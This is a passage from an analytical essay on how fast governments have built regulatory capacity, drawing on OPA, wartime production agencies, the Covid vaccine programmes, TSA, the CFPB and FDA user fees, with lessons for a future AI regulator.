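Output rose sharply in these years, but much of the rise began before the WPB existed. American factories made roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. By the end of 1941 the government had committed about $5.9 billion to 738 plant projects, according to *Victory* (1942). Rockoff, in *Price and Production Controls in World War II*, attributes the surge to a building boom that started in 1941 and 1942, and argues that financial incentives and patriotism drew resources into war work while OPA and the WPB were still developing their policies. If he is right, the aircraft figures are weak evidence of how quickly a government can learn to regulate.

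The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) also relied on spending. It grew out of a research committee that Roosevelt approved in June 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It paid universities and companies to do the work instead of building large laboratories of its own. Its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in late 1940, soon after British scientists brought over a device for generating powerful microwaves. The work moved quickly because the scientists were already trained and the device already worked.

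Britain founded its Ministry of Munitions in June 1915, during a shortage of shells. A law passed in July let the ministry designate private factories as "controlled establishments", limit their profits and restrict strikes. Special tribunals punished breaches. British shell output rose from about 6 million in 1915 to about 46 million in 1916 and 76 million in 1917, though the War Office had ordered many of the early shells before the ministry existed. The ministry was much slower to make shells reliable than to increase output, and a large number of those fired on the Somme in 1916 failed to explode.

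| Body | Mandate | First useful work | Full strength | Time from mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Price Administration | January 1942 | General price ceiling, May 1942 | Community-wide ceilings and price panels, spring 1943 | 3 to 15 months |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Regional offices and penalties, spring 1942 | Reliable system for sharing out metals, mid-1943 | 2 to 18 months |
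| OSRD and its predecessor | June 1940 | Radar laboratory, late 1940 | About 1944 | 5 months to 4 years |
| Ministry of Munitions | June 1915 | Control of private factories, summer 1915 | 1917 | 2 months to 2 years |

The dates for full strength are judgements, and a stricter standard would give later ones. In all four cases, though, the body was doing useful work within six months of its mandate and needed at least another year to do its job well.

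### Earlier plans, earlier agencies and idle resources

These building times look short partly because they are measured from a late starting date. OPA's price staff had been at work for 20 months before the Act. Measured from May 1940, they took two years to reach the general ceiling and three to reach the system of 1943. The WPB inherited staff and unfinished business from earlier bodies, and Roosevelt still had to create an Office of War Mobilization in May 1943 to coordinate the agencies. Counting the WPB but not the boards Roosevelt replaced would include only the successes.

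It is harder to tell whether the earlier bodies failed through inexperience or through weak powers, but on prices the evidence points mostly to weak powers. Bernard Baruch, who had run industrial mobilisation in the First World War, advocated a general ceiling on prices, wages and rents before the United States entered the Second. Officials chose instead to control prices product by product, partly because they doubted that the public would accept anything stricter, and moved to a general ceiling only in April 1942. *Fighting Inflation* gives early 1941 as the ideal date but suggests that the country probably would not have supported a general ceiling then. So the government had a workable plan more than a year before it had the political support to use it.

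Political support also continued to grow after the law passed. According to a 1946 account by the Office of Price Administration (OPA), agreement on the need for a determined effort against inflation became general only in the spring of 1943. If a full mandate includes that agreement, OPA spent part of the 15 months in the table waiting for its mandate, not building capacity. But OPA was also learning during those months, so we cannot tell from the dates how much of the improvement came from growing support and how much from learning.

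The production agencies could also expand output without taking every worker from another job, because about one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940 and many factories had spare capacity. An AI regulator would lack this advantage, since very few people who can evaluate frontier models are looking for work.

### Staff on loan from industry

Wartime governments found managers quickly by borrowing them from business. In Washington some were called "dollar-a-year men", because the government paid them a token salary while their companies kept paying their regular salaries. They knew how factories worked and which orders a company could meet. In January 1942 a Senate committee under Harry Truman warned that they could not easily forget their employers' interests. Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who ran the War Production Board, kept using them because he thought he could not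 get enough expertise otherwise. David Lloyd George had recruited businessmen into Britain's Ministry of Munitions for similar reasons.

The government handled the conflict differently for prices. From 1940 it kept price powers away from the agencies responsible for production because, according to *Fighting Inflation*, such agencies tended to identify with producers' interests. The Department of Agriculture, for example, had spent years trying to raise farm incomes, and once the war had made food scarce, its secretary questioned whether a separate agency should set ceilings on farm prices. OPA still hired from business, but its main task was to hold down what producers could charge.

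An AI regulator that borrowed staff from the companies it oversees would face the same conflict. It could let them design tests or explain how a model was built, but exclude them from decisions about their own employer. The regulator would then lose some of their expertise where it mattered most, but officials who expect to return to a company have an obvious reason not to anger it.

### How fast the capacity disappeared

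Wartime controls ended about as fast as they had begun. The government dissolved the War Production Board in November 1945, within three months of Japan's surrender. By the end of that year, the Office of Price Administration had stopped rationing everything except sugar. Many of its experienced staff returned to private business just as companies' requests for price changes rose sharply.

Political support weakened too. Wholesale prices rose nearly nine times as fast between March and June 1946 as over the previous three years, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*. President Truman vetoed a weaker replacement for the price law, which then expired at the end of June. In late July he signed the resolution *Extending the effective period of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* (1946), which on paper kept controls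 in force for another year. The administration folded OPA into a temporary office that December and abolished it in May 1947, 21 months after the war ended.

The experience of the United States after the First World War shows the risk of dismantling regulatory capacity that a government may need again. It dropped its controls within weeks of the armistice in 1918. Prices jumped in the spring of 1919, and when officials tried to restore the controls, the staff who had run them had dispersed. A generation later, price controllers again spent 20 months without adequate powers.

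Wartime research capacity lasted longer than the capacity to control prices. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that spending by the Office of Scientific Research and Development helped create clusters of high-technology industry that persisted until at least the 1970s, although the agency closed in 1947. The scientists and companies it had funded could go on using what they had learned, whereas Office of Price Administration investigators' skill at catching overcharging was of little public use once price ceilings ended.

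### Regulating a few companies in peacetime

The most useful lesson for AI is that a regulator can begin with a blunt rule based on facts companies already have, and improve it later. OPA froze prices at their March level before it knew what most of them should be. A legislature could similarly forbid AI companies to weaken the safeguards they had in place on a certain date unless the regulator agreed. The regulator would need some way to verify what those safeguards were, but it would not have to decide in advance which were best. The asparagus problem would soon appear in another form, because a safeguard that suits one model may be useless or harmful in the next. A freeze would therefore give the regulator some months to improve the rule, during which it would need enough staff to handle requests for exceptions.

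OPA's experience also supports hiring before the law passes and creating a fast appeals process that leaves rules in force while judges consider them. Peacetime courts might resist that kind of appeals process. The justices upheld OPA's procedure during a war, and Congress made notice and comment the general rule for federal agencies in June 1946, when OPA was already in decline. A peacetime legislature could still set short deadlines for appeals, but companies would probably find it easier to delay.

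An AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen developers instead of 600,000 shops, so it would not need thousands of local boards or tens of thousands of volunteers. Even a few hundred people would give it far more staff per company than OPA ever had. But OPA's checks were easier. It could train a volunteer to compare a price tag with a list. Shoppers could make the same check, and they had a reason to because they could sue for triple the overcharge. Users of an AI model usually cannot tell whether it would help someone attack a power grid, and more volunteers would not solve that problem.

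Price control can also tolerate more failure than safety review of AI models. It can still keep inflation down when a sixth of the meat trade escapes it, but if a regulator stops five of six dangerous models, the one it misses may do most of the damage the regulator was created to prevent. OPA became useful within months partly because price control could do a great deal of good even when it worked badly. Its record is therefore reasonable evidence for how soon a government could enforce simple duties on AI companies, but weak evidence for how soon it could judge whether a model is safe to release.

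## What do the pandemic vaccine programmes show about speed?

During the pandemic in 2020, medicines regulators had to judge whether new products were safe, which the Office of Price Administration never had to do when it set prices. A vaccine usually takes at least ten years to develop, but the UK and the United States were both vaccinating the public by mid-December 2020, less than a year after their first cases of Covid-19.

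Each government had launched a special vaccine programme that spring, and the British one became the model for the UK's 2023 AI taskforce. Supporters of the mandate view can fairly cite both programmes as examples of what money and political backing achieve in a few months. But many of the scientists, trial networks and regulators had been at work for years before the pandemic, and other emergency programmes in 2020 went badly.

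### Paying companies not to wait

Companies normally develop a vaccine in stages. They test it on animals, then on a small group of healthy volunteers (phase 1), then on a few dozen to several hundred people (phase 2) and finally on a group that may include thousands (phase 3). Large-scale production usually comes last, because few companies will pay for millions of doses of a vaccine that may not work.

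Waiting for trial results before producing a vaccine in bulk saves money but takes time. Suppose the final trial takes six months and producing the first large batch of doses takes another six. Doing one after the other takes a year. Doing both at once takes six months, but the company has to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails. If the doses cost £200 million and the vaccine has a 60% chance of failing, the expected loss from starting early is £120 million. These figures are invented, but a government facing lockdowns and thousands of deaths would gladly pay that much to save six months.

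The US government took on losses of this kind through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments announced on 15 May 2020. By the end of the year the two departments had committed about $13 billion. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), vaccine companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended. Some did certain animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on data from other vaccines of the same type. GAO later recorded that, between July and November 2020, the government signed production deals for all six vaccines it backed, before the US regulator had authorised any of them.

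The UK government created its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how officials chose which vaccines to buy. They counted about 190 in development worldwide, shortlisted 23 and prioritised 12 for detailed checks. By 8 December the government had signed contracts for five vaccines, covering 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator approved any vaccine. Only one contract promised a full refund if the vaccine was not approved, and two offered no refund. In four of the five contracts, the government also accepted unlimited liability for successful claims against the company over side effects.

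Buying several vaccines was a sensible response to uncertainty. In June 2020 officials put the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the UK public on schedule at between 26% and 77%. If each of five vaccines has a 30% chance of working and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The Taskforce deliberately bought different types of vaccine, which made it less likely that they would all fail for the same reason. A government could similarly fund several rival tests for the same AI danger and keep whichever proves most reliable. Hiring inspectors before a law passes, as OPA hired price specialists, would carry a similar risk, because the work is wasted if the bill fails.

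### A small team with access to the Prime Minister

The British government set up the Taskforce because it worried that civil servants did not know enough to secure vaccines quickly. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its chair in May 2020 and reported directly to the Prime Minister. By December the Taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, including civil servants, contractors and specialists from industry.

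The Taskforce expected its running costs to reach £91 million by the 2022–23 financial year, about 1.5% of the £6.2 billion that the business department planned to invest. Nearly all the rest would go on buying and making vaccines, so a government could pay for an expert team of the same size with a small fraction of the £6.2 billion. The UK's public funding for AISI is already several times the Taskforce's running costs.

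The UK moved quickly without the single accountable head to which people often attribute this kind of speed. The Taskforce's chair set the strategy but was not accountable to either of the departments involved. A separate official was accountable for the Taskforce's performance, and the government settled the details of that official's duties only in November 2020, the month it signed the last of the five contracts. Bingham's direct access to the Prime Minister probably mattered more than clear lines of accountability.

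The money also came in stages. The business department's planned spending rose from £5.2 billion in June to £6.2 billion in November, as officials learned more about what they would need. When vaccinations began, the Treasury had not yet approved all of the £4.9 billion that the health department expected to spend on giving the vaccines in England, but it had approved £656 million early so that preparations could start. A full mandate required the Treasury to answer departments' requests quickly, but not to approve all the spending in advance.

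Ministers saved time by deciding on each vaccine as information arrived, instead of waiting to compare them all. But the National Audit Office noted that the reports on each vaccine had no common scoring system, which made it harder to compare how officials had selected them. Although a government buying vaccines can tolerate this, it would be a much bigger problem for a regulator, because a company that lost a case could cite the lack of common scoring criteria in court.

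### Doses delivered and doses delayed

The UK approved its first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020 and began using it six days later. It was also the first country to use the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. By the end of October 2021, 85% of adults in England had received two doses. The total was more than 87 million doses, over six times as many as in the previous annual flu programme, according to the newspaper The Post's report of the National Audit Office's findings.

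These results were worth a great deal. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. The programme's total funding up to March 2022 was £8.3 billion. Even if it prevented only half the estimated deaths, it cost about £130,000 per death prevented, without counting its other benefits.

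Operation Warp Speed had a similar start. Americans received their first doses outside trials on 14 December 2020, seven months after the programme's launch. Production took longer. The government wanted 300 million doses. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million, about a third of what the two with authorised vaccines had agreed to supply by the end of March.

GAO attributed the difficulties partly to shortages that even a programme with $13 billion could not quickly fix. At one factory, materials that used to arrive within a week took four to 12 weeks. Skilled workers were also scarce and could not be trained in time, so officials sped up visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two factories until the companies could hire their own.

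### How the regulators moved faster

Regulators, rather than the programmes themselves, decided whether the vaccines were safe. In the UK this was the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and in the US it was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reputation had taken decades to build.

Companies normally send a regulator all their evidence in one package. During the pandemic the MHRA used rolling review, examining each set of results as it became available. Suppose a company produces three sets of results two months apart, and each takes a month to review. A regulator that waits for everything starts after six months and finishes after nine. With rolling review it finishes after seven, because it has already reviewed the first two sets. The reviewers do the same amount of work either way, but with rolling review they start earlier and may waste some of it on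 a vaccine that later fails.

A lawyer for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) told a hearing that, according to the inquiry's experts, this process did not make the vaccines or the trials less safe or effective. During trials, companies still had to report any serious and unexpected reaction that the vaccine might have caused.

The FDA used emergency use authorisation, an existing power in federal law. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA can temporarily allow an unapproved product that meets certain conditions. For Covid-19 vaccines, it wanted adequate information about manufacturing and phase 3 results that demonstrated safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner". It expected companies to apply for a full licence later. Every company still ran small early trials, collecting initial data on safety and antibodies from a few participants before starting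 large ones.

The two vaccines that the FDA authorised in December 2020 each had an efficacy of about 95%, which means that if 200 people fell ill in a group given a dummy injection, about ten would fall ill in a vaccinated group of the same size. Before authorisation, the companies had monitored participants for side effects for about two months. The FDA mainly gave up longer follow-up before public use, and the trials continued afterwards to collect that data.

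A slower review would also have missed some harms. Suppose 20,000 people in a trial receive a vaccine that causes a serious side effect in one person in 100,000. There is about an 82% chance that none of them will have it. Regulators can find such an effect only by monitoring many more people who take the vaccine. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, a summary of her findings as chair of the UK inquiry, Hallett concludes that the authorities identified safety concerns quickly, although the vaccines did harm a small minority of people. She wants regulators to have up-to-date patient data from across the UK so that they can monitor new vaccines faster.

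Rolling review also depends on having reviewers free when each set of results arrives. An agency that already employs vaccine reviewers can move them to urgent applications and delay less urgent ones, but a new agency would have no reviewers to reassign.

An AI regulator could use the same method by examining a company's evidence while a model is still in training, but it would find it harder to be as confident in the result. The MHRA and the FDA already knew what a good vaccine trial looked like, so they could tell which steps companies could safely overlap and which had to come first. Nobody yet knows what makes a good test of whether an AI model is deceiving its testers.

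### What existed before 2020

Hallett attributes the UK's success partly to decades of research around the world, including work on mRNA vaccines, many of which scientists first conceived as cancer treatments. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that prompt the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus. Once scientists have a working design, they can adapt it to a new virus largely by changing the instructions. She also credits the country's clinical research infrastructure and existing groups such as the UK Vaccine Network, alongside the Taskforce, the government's willingness to risk money and the MHRA's new approach.

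The early dates support her emphasis on preparation. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 12 January 2020. The first US clinical trials began by the end of March, before either the Vaccine Taskforce or Operation Warp Speed existed. Officials at the Taskforce found 190 vaccines in development that April because so many laboratories already knew how to start.

But those decades of research had not been enough on their own for any company to bring an mRNA vaccine into general use before the pandemic. Covid-19 treatments are another useful comparison, because British researchers working on them used much of the same national infrastructure as those working on vaccines. A lawyer for one group told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the vaccine programme had received the highest possible priority, independence and funding, while the therapeutics programme was slower, more bureaucratic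 and more limited in its results.

The lawyer was making a case for people whom vaccines could not protect, and effective drugs may have been harder to find. The greatest British success with treatments was dexamethasone. Doctors already used it as an anti-inflammatory, so researchers only had to organise a large trial that could show it worked against Covid. Hallett cites an estimate that it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

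Vaccine manufacturing was a weak point from the start. The Taskforce had much the same political backing for it as for buying vaccines, but less to work with. The government committed £93 million to expand a manufacturing and innovation centre and bring its planned opening forward from summer 2022 to the end of 2021. *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025), by Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK, recounts later evidence from Clive Dix, a former chair of the Taskforce, about the centre's failure, the UK's lack of manufacturing capacity and an unsuccessful attempt to arrange for GSK, the country's second-largest drug company, to make Covid-19 vaccines in the UK. The Taskforce could buy millions of doses from companies that knew how to make them, but it could not get the unfinished centre producing vaccines in time.

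### The first American test kits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, began developing a test for the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The first kits sometimes gave false positives. According to Medical Xpress' *CDC internal investigation probes first batch of COVID-19 tests* (2021), CDC scientists traced the problem to flaws in the test's design and contamination of one of its components.

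Officials took some time to settle on this explanation. In its June 2020 *Summary of the Findings*, the Office of the General Counsel at the health department (HHS) described contamination only as likely. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* notes that this first account attributed the failure to one CDC laboratory and did not identify the design flaw. The HHS Office of Inspector General later examined the checks that the CDC should have used to catch its own mistakes. Its report, *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), found that weaknesses in those checks led to the failure, but acknowledged that the agency did eventually produce a working kit.

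The delay did serious damage. An independent panel concluded that public health agencies did not know how fast or how widely the virus was spreading, and were slow to recommend changes in behaviour or bring in protective measures (reported in Medical Xpress, 2023).

The CDC was an old and admired agency, so its test failure counts against the idea that institutions become competent simply by lasting. But it is also a poor example of a well-funded programme failing. BuzzFeed News found that Congress, presidents and the CDC's own leaders had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades, and that the small laboratory behind the test was underfunded and overburdened. This neglect had apparently eroded capacity that took years to build, so more money in January 2020 would have helped less than the same money five years earlier.

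### NHS Test and Trace

England's NHS Test and Trace had ample money. The total budget for test, trace and isolate programmes was £37 billion, according to *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025) by Garden Court North Chambers, a group of barristers. In December 2020 the government expected to spend £11.7 billion on vaccines, about a third as much, although the two budgets covered different periods.

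The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but that the government had no system for widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months. In March it gave up community testing and contact tracing because it lacked tests, equipment and processing capacity. The failure to scale up testing left the government "effectively blind" to the spread of the virus, a phrase quoted in LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*.

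The inquiry attributed this only partly to a lack of existing capacity. It also found that when ministers first tried to expand the system, they planned poorly, did not know what public and private laboratories could already do, and failed to work with those laboratories or with local authorities that had expertise in contact tracing. The new programme therefore left some useful capacity unused. The health department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government accepts it should have been better prepared.

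The inquiry found that Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had markedly lower death rates in the first six months. Death rates also depend on borders, age and other factors, so the comparison cannot show how much difference preparation itself made.

The inquiry judged Test and Trace "extremely effective" once established. This is some evidence for the mandate view, because a government with enough money built a national system in months, even after a bad start. But a positive test reduces infections only if the person then isolates, and Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that many people had too little financial and practical support to do so. A regulator faces a similar limit, because a test that finds a dangerous AI model does no good unless the company has to act on the result.

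### Creating capacity and releasing it

A mandate can raise capacity in two ways. It can create capacity, by training people, developing methods and building facilities that did not exist before. It can also release capacity, by moving existing people and facilities onto a new task. If K is a country's stock of relevant people, methods and facilities, and u is the share of them working on the task, then

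useful capacity = u × K.

A government can raise u within weeks, but K usually grows much more slowly. Suppose two countries each raise the share of their vaccine specialists working on an urgent project from 10% to 80%. If the first has 1,000 specialists, the number on the project rises from 100 to 800. If the second has only 20, it rises from 2 to 16. The 700 people added in the first country were already specialists, so the increase does not show that political will can produce experts in a few weeks.

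By this measure, the vaccine programmes mostly released existing capacity. They paid companies to use their skills on one disease and to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The MHRA and the FDA rearranged work that their staff already knew how to do. The Taskforce was new, but it recruited many people who already had the necessary skills. The results were much worse where the UK had to create vaccine manufacturing.

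Even so, the mandate was essential. Without it, the same researchers would probably have taken years longer, as the usual timetable for vaccines suggests. Supporters of the time view can't explain the speed by decades of earlier research alone, because that research hadn't produced an mRNA vaccine that the public could use.

The contrast between vaccines and Test and Trace does not cleanly isolate the effect of earlier capacity. The Taskforce was better connected to existing experts, but it was also buying a product that needed much less public cooperation after delivery. Luck also mattered, because the official estimate of June 2020 left a substantial chance that the programme would fail. If no vaccine had worked, people would now see the same decisions, made by the same team at the same speed, as a warning against hurried spending.

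Mandates also created some capacity quickly. Officials estimated in September 2020 that giving the vaccines might require 46,000 staff, and Test and Trace had to expand far beyond the small system it replaced. Many of these jobs, like those of OPA's volunteer price checkers, were quick to learn. How long it takes to create capacity depends heavily on which skill is missing.

An AI regulator could borrow people who inspect companies' information security, investigate accidents or prepare cases for court, and put them to work on AI companies within months. But specialists who can judge a frontier model's most dangerous abilities are much scarcer. If a law required AI companies to share their test results, the regulator would gain some of their staff's knowledge without hiring anyone. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice when the results were wrong, and the vaccine programmes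 are little guide to how long training them would take.

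## How fast have peacetime regulators grown once given law and money?

Peacetime regulators are a closer comparison for an AI regulator than price controllers or vaccine programmes, because they recruit in an ordinary labour market, defend their decisions in ordinary courts and have to keep working for years. Two American agencies and one in the United Arab Emirates, all founded since 2001, did useful work within three years of receiving a law and a budget. Agencies that received a law without enough staff, or with a legal test they could hardly meet, did much worse, and some stayed weak for decades.

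### Airport screeners in a year

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. It gave the agency one year to put federal employees in place of the private screeners who checked airline passengers, and until the end of 2002 to do the same for baggage. Few peacetime agencies have grown as fast, although TSA's screeners do the searching themselves, whereas an AI regulator would mostly check on companies.

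TSA started with 12 employees. By 31 December 2002 it had hired 56,267 screeners, according to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005). In mid-July of that year, four months before the passenger-screening deadline, it had only 2,475 passenger screeners at work. By autumn it was hiring about 5,000 screeners a week, and it met the deadline with more than 44,000 at 429 airports, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002).

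Officials managed this by borrowing executives from companies and other parts of government, and by paying contractors to do most of the recruiting. Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003) describes how they wrote job descriptions, designed aptitude tests and developed training courses in days or weeks each, instead of the usual weeks or months.

Hiring screeners this quickly was expensive. NCS Pearson, the main recruitment contractor, had planned to assess about 35,000 applicants and find 30,000 screeners for $104 million. TSA had not yet decided how many screeners it needed. Within a month of signing, it told the company to open about 150 temporary assessment centres near airports, apparently without working out what they would cost. Far more applicants failed than expected, and the price rose to $741 million. The cost per screener hired rose from a planned $3,500 or so to about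 $13,200. Auditors found that $298 million of the contractor's expenses lacked adequate documentation. Some of the increase came from bad planning that might have been avoided on a slower schedule. The DHS Office of Inspector General could not say what the original plan would have cost.

TSA also fell behind on checking the people it hired. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found that some screeners had started work before their criminal record checks were complete. More than 500 boxes of paperwork sat unprocessed for months. At the end of May 2003, over half the screeners still had at least one check outstanding. A congressional subcommittee then ordered TSA to clear the backlog by October, and TSA largely did so after adding staff and reorganising the office responsible.

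Screeners had also been bad at finding weapons long before TSA existed. They missed 13% of the test objects that government agents carried through checkpoints in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and did worse in the late 1990s as the tests became more realistic. TSA raised basic training from 12 to 40 hours in the classroom and from 40 to 60 hours on the job. But GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) found that, almost two years after TSA's founding, the agency collected little information on how well its screeners detected threats. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) reported that undercover tests were still finding weaknesses at airports of every size.

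Five airports had kept private screeners as an experiment, and GAO found in 2004 that they performed about as well as federal screeners in undercover tests. Both groups had weaknesses. TSA had at first required the private companies to follow all of its own procedures, so the trial mostly compared employers and gave little evidence on whether different methods would work better. By 2005 the department's inspector general thought that large improvements might require new technology, and TSA agreed, according to Government Executive's *TSA criticized as private companies wait for airport screening contracts* (2005).

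Another decade of experience did not solve the problem. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, told Congress that the results of undercover tests in the summer of 2015 had been "troubling". Another classified audit, issued in November 2025, again found serious vulnerabilities. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department limited one key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so for months TSA could not read about a problem it had to fix.

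With a strong mandate, TSA hired and trained a national workforce in a year, but its detection is still unreliable after two decades of practice. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it hired several hundred evaluators by a legal deadline but gave them tests that miss the most dangerous behaviour.

### A consumer regulator in two years

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is more like the agency that supporters of AI regulation want, because it writes rules for private companies, examines their records and penalises those that break the law. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. It took over powers under 18 consumer laws, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Seven agencies had previously shared this work.

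The Act allowed six to 18 months between the signing and the transfer of these powers, and the Treasury Secretary chose 12, which gave the staff a year to prepare before they had to supervise anyone. Treasury officials had begun preparing in May 2010, two months before the law passed, by commissioning a study of what helps new agencies succeed, according to the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011).

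The CFPB had little trouble with money, because it draws its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings without a yearly vote in Congress. It expected to spend $143 million in the 2011 fiscal year and $329 million in 2012. It designed its pay to match the Federal Reserve's, which is well above ordinary government scales. To save time, it used the Treasury's computer systems and planned to store its examination records in software that another banking regulator already had.

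By the end of 2011 the CFPB had more than 750 employees, including over 230 from other agencies, according to its *Semi-Annual Report of The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2012). The bureau had begun examining the country's largest banks and was handling complaints about credit cards and mortgages.

The CFPB lacked a director. Republican senators had pledged to block any nominee unless Congress restructured the agency. The Treasury Secretary could exercise the powers that came from older agencies, but without a director the CFPB could not examine payday lenders and many other nonbank companies, or use its new power to prohibit unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray on 4 January 2012, bypassing the Senate. By 30 January the CFPB had launched its nonbank supervision programme and issued rules on international money transfers. The staff had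 prepared the supervision programme for months, so the episode resembles OPA's food ceilings, where the people were also ready but one piece of the mandate was missing.

The CFPB announced its first public enforcement action on 18 July 2012, as CNNMoney's *Capital One to pay $210 million in fines, consumer refunds* (2012) reported. Capital One had to refund about $140 million to two million customers it had misled into buying extras with their credit cards, and pay the CFPB a $25 million penalty. The action came two years after the law passed and just under one year after the agency opened. The agency finished its main mortgage rules in January 2013, by the date Congress had set.

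GAO gave the CFPB's first accounts a clean opinion and judged its financial controls effective, which at least distinguishes it from TSA in its first year. The Capital One case is better evidence that the CFPB was competent at its actual job, because it found the misconduct through one of its own examinations. We can't tell from either how much misconduct the CFPB missed.

The CFPB could move this fast partly because it inherited people, laws and methods. Bank examiners already existed, and courts had tested legal definitions of deception for decades. An AI regulator could inherit lawyers and investigators, but few model evaluators.

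The CFPB's later history shows that an agency also needs continued political backing. In February 2025 its acting director announced plans to cut its staff by 90%, and a court stopped him. A revised plan of March 2026 would have cut it from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). An appeals court refused to let the layoffs start in June, and National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that the staff remain protected while the Senate considers a new director. The administration has found other ways to weaken the agency. *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans* (Cai, 2026) describes an order moving all staff to Washington, which is likely to make some resign. Secure funding has helped the CFPB survive hostile leadership, but it has not prevented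 the damage.

### Faster drug reviews, and what deadlines did to them

In 1992 the FDA already had legal authority, a strong reputation and experienced reviewers, but too few of them. New drugs waited so long for a decision that patients' groups and drug companies complained. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In exchange, the FDA committed to targets for how quickly it would decide.

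The fees paid for roughly 600 additional reviewers over the next five years. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of the drop came from companies learning to submit better applications, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that a typical new drug needed fewer rounds of review. But Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and several colleagues concluded in 2003 that extra staff, however funded, explained the faster reviews better than the switch to industry money.

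The targets were also linked to safety problems. In 1997 Congress and the FDA shortened the target for standard applications to ten months, keeping six months for priority drugs. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the fees when Congress next had to renew them, so reviewers had a strong reason to decide just before the deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. The trade magazine MM&M reported that 14% of 97 such drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others from the same period. The problems included withdrawals from the market and new safety warnings on labels.

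Difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. If they are also more dangerous, the deadline may not be what makes drugs approved near it riskier. Carpenter's team could partly test this. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* (2008), they used approval times for every new drug compound the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to compare the pattern before and after the fee law. If difficulty alone were responsible, drugs approved after a similar length of review should have looked just as risky before the deadlines existed.

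The percentages also imply small numbers, about 14 troubled drugs among those approved near a deadline and six or seven among the rest. If the researchers had misdated four of those 14, the rates would become about 11% and 5%, and the ratio between them would fall by more than half. FDA staff argued in a reply in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that the difference was no longer statistically reliable once they had corrected them. Carpenter's team revised its data and still found an association, though a weaker one.

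Even if the association is real, the fee law may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years.

The difference between adding staff and imposing deadlines matters when designing an AI regulator. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter's team as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they thought would keep reviews equally fast with less risk. If a law gave an AI regulator 60 days to examine each new model, after which the company could release it, reviewers would face the same pressure as the FDA's with far less experience. An agency that depends on company fees for its budget may also become reluctant to disappoint those companies. The FDA article calls the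 result a "more cooperative relationship" and treats fees as a second-best option for a country that won't fund the agency through taxes.

### A nuclear regulator built with foreign experts

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear power industry when it published its policy on nuclear energy in April 2008. In autumn 2009 a law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation. Its first director general, William Travers, had been the most senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he recruited many of its staff from established regulators abroad.

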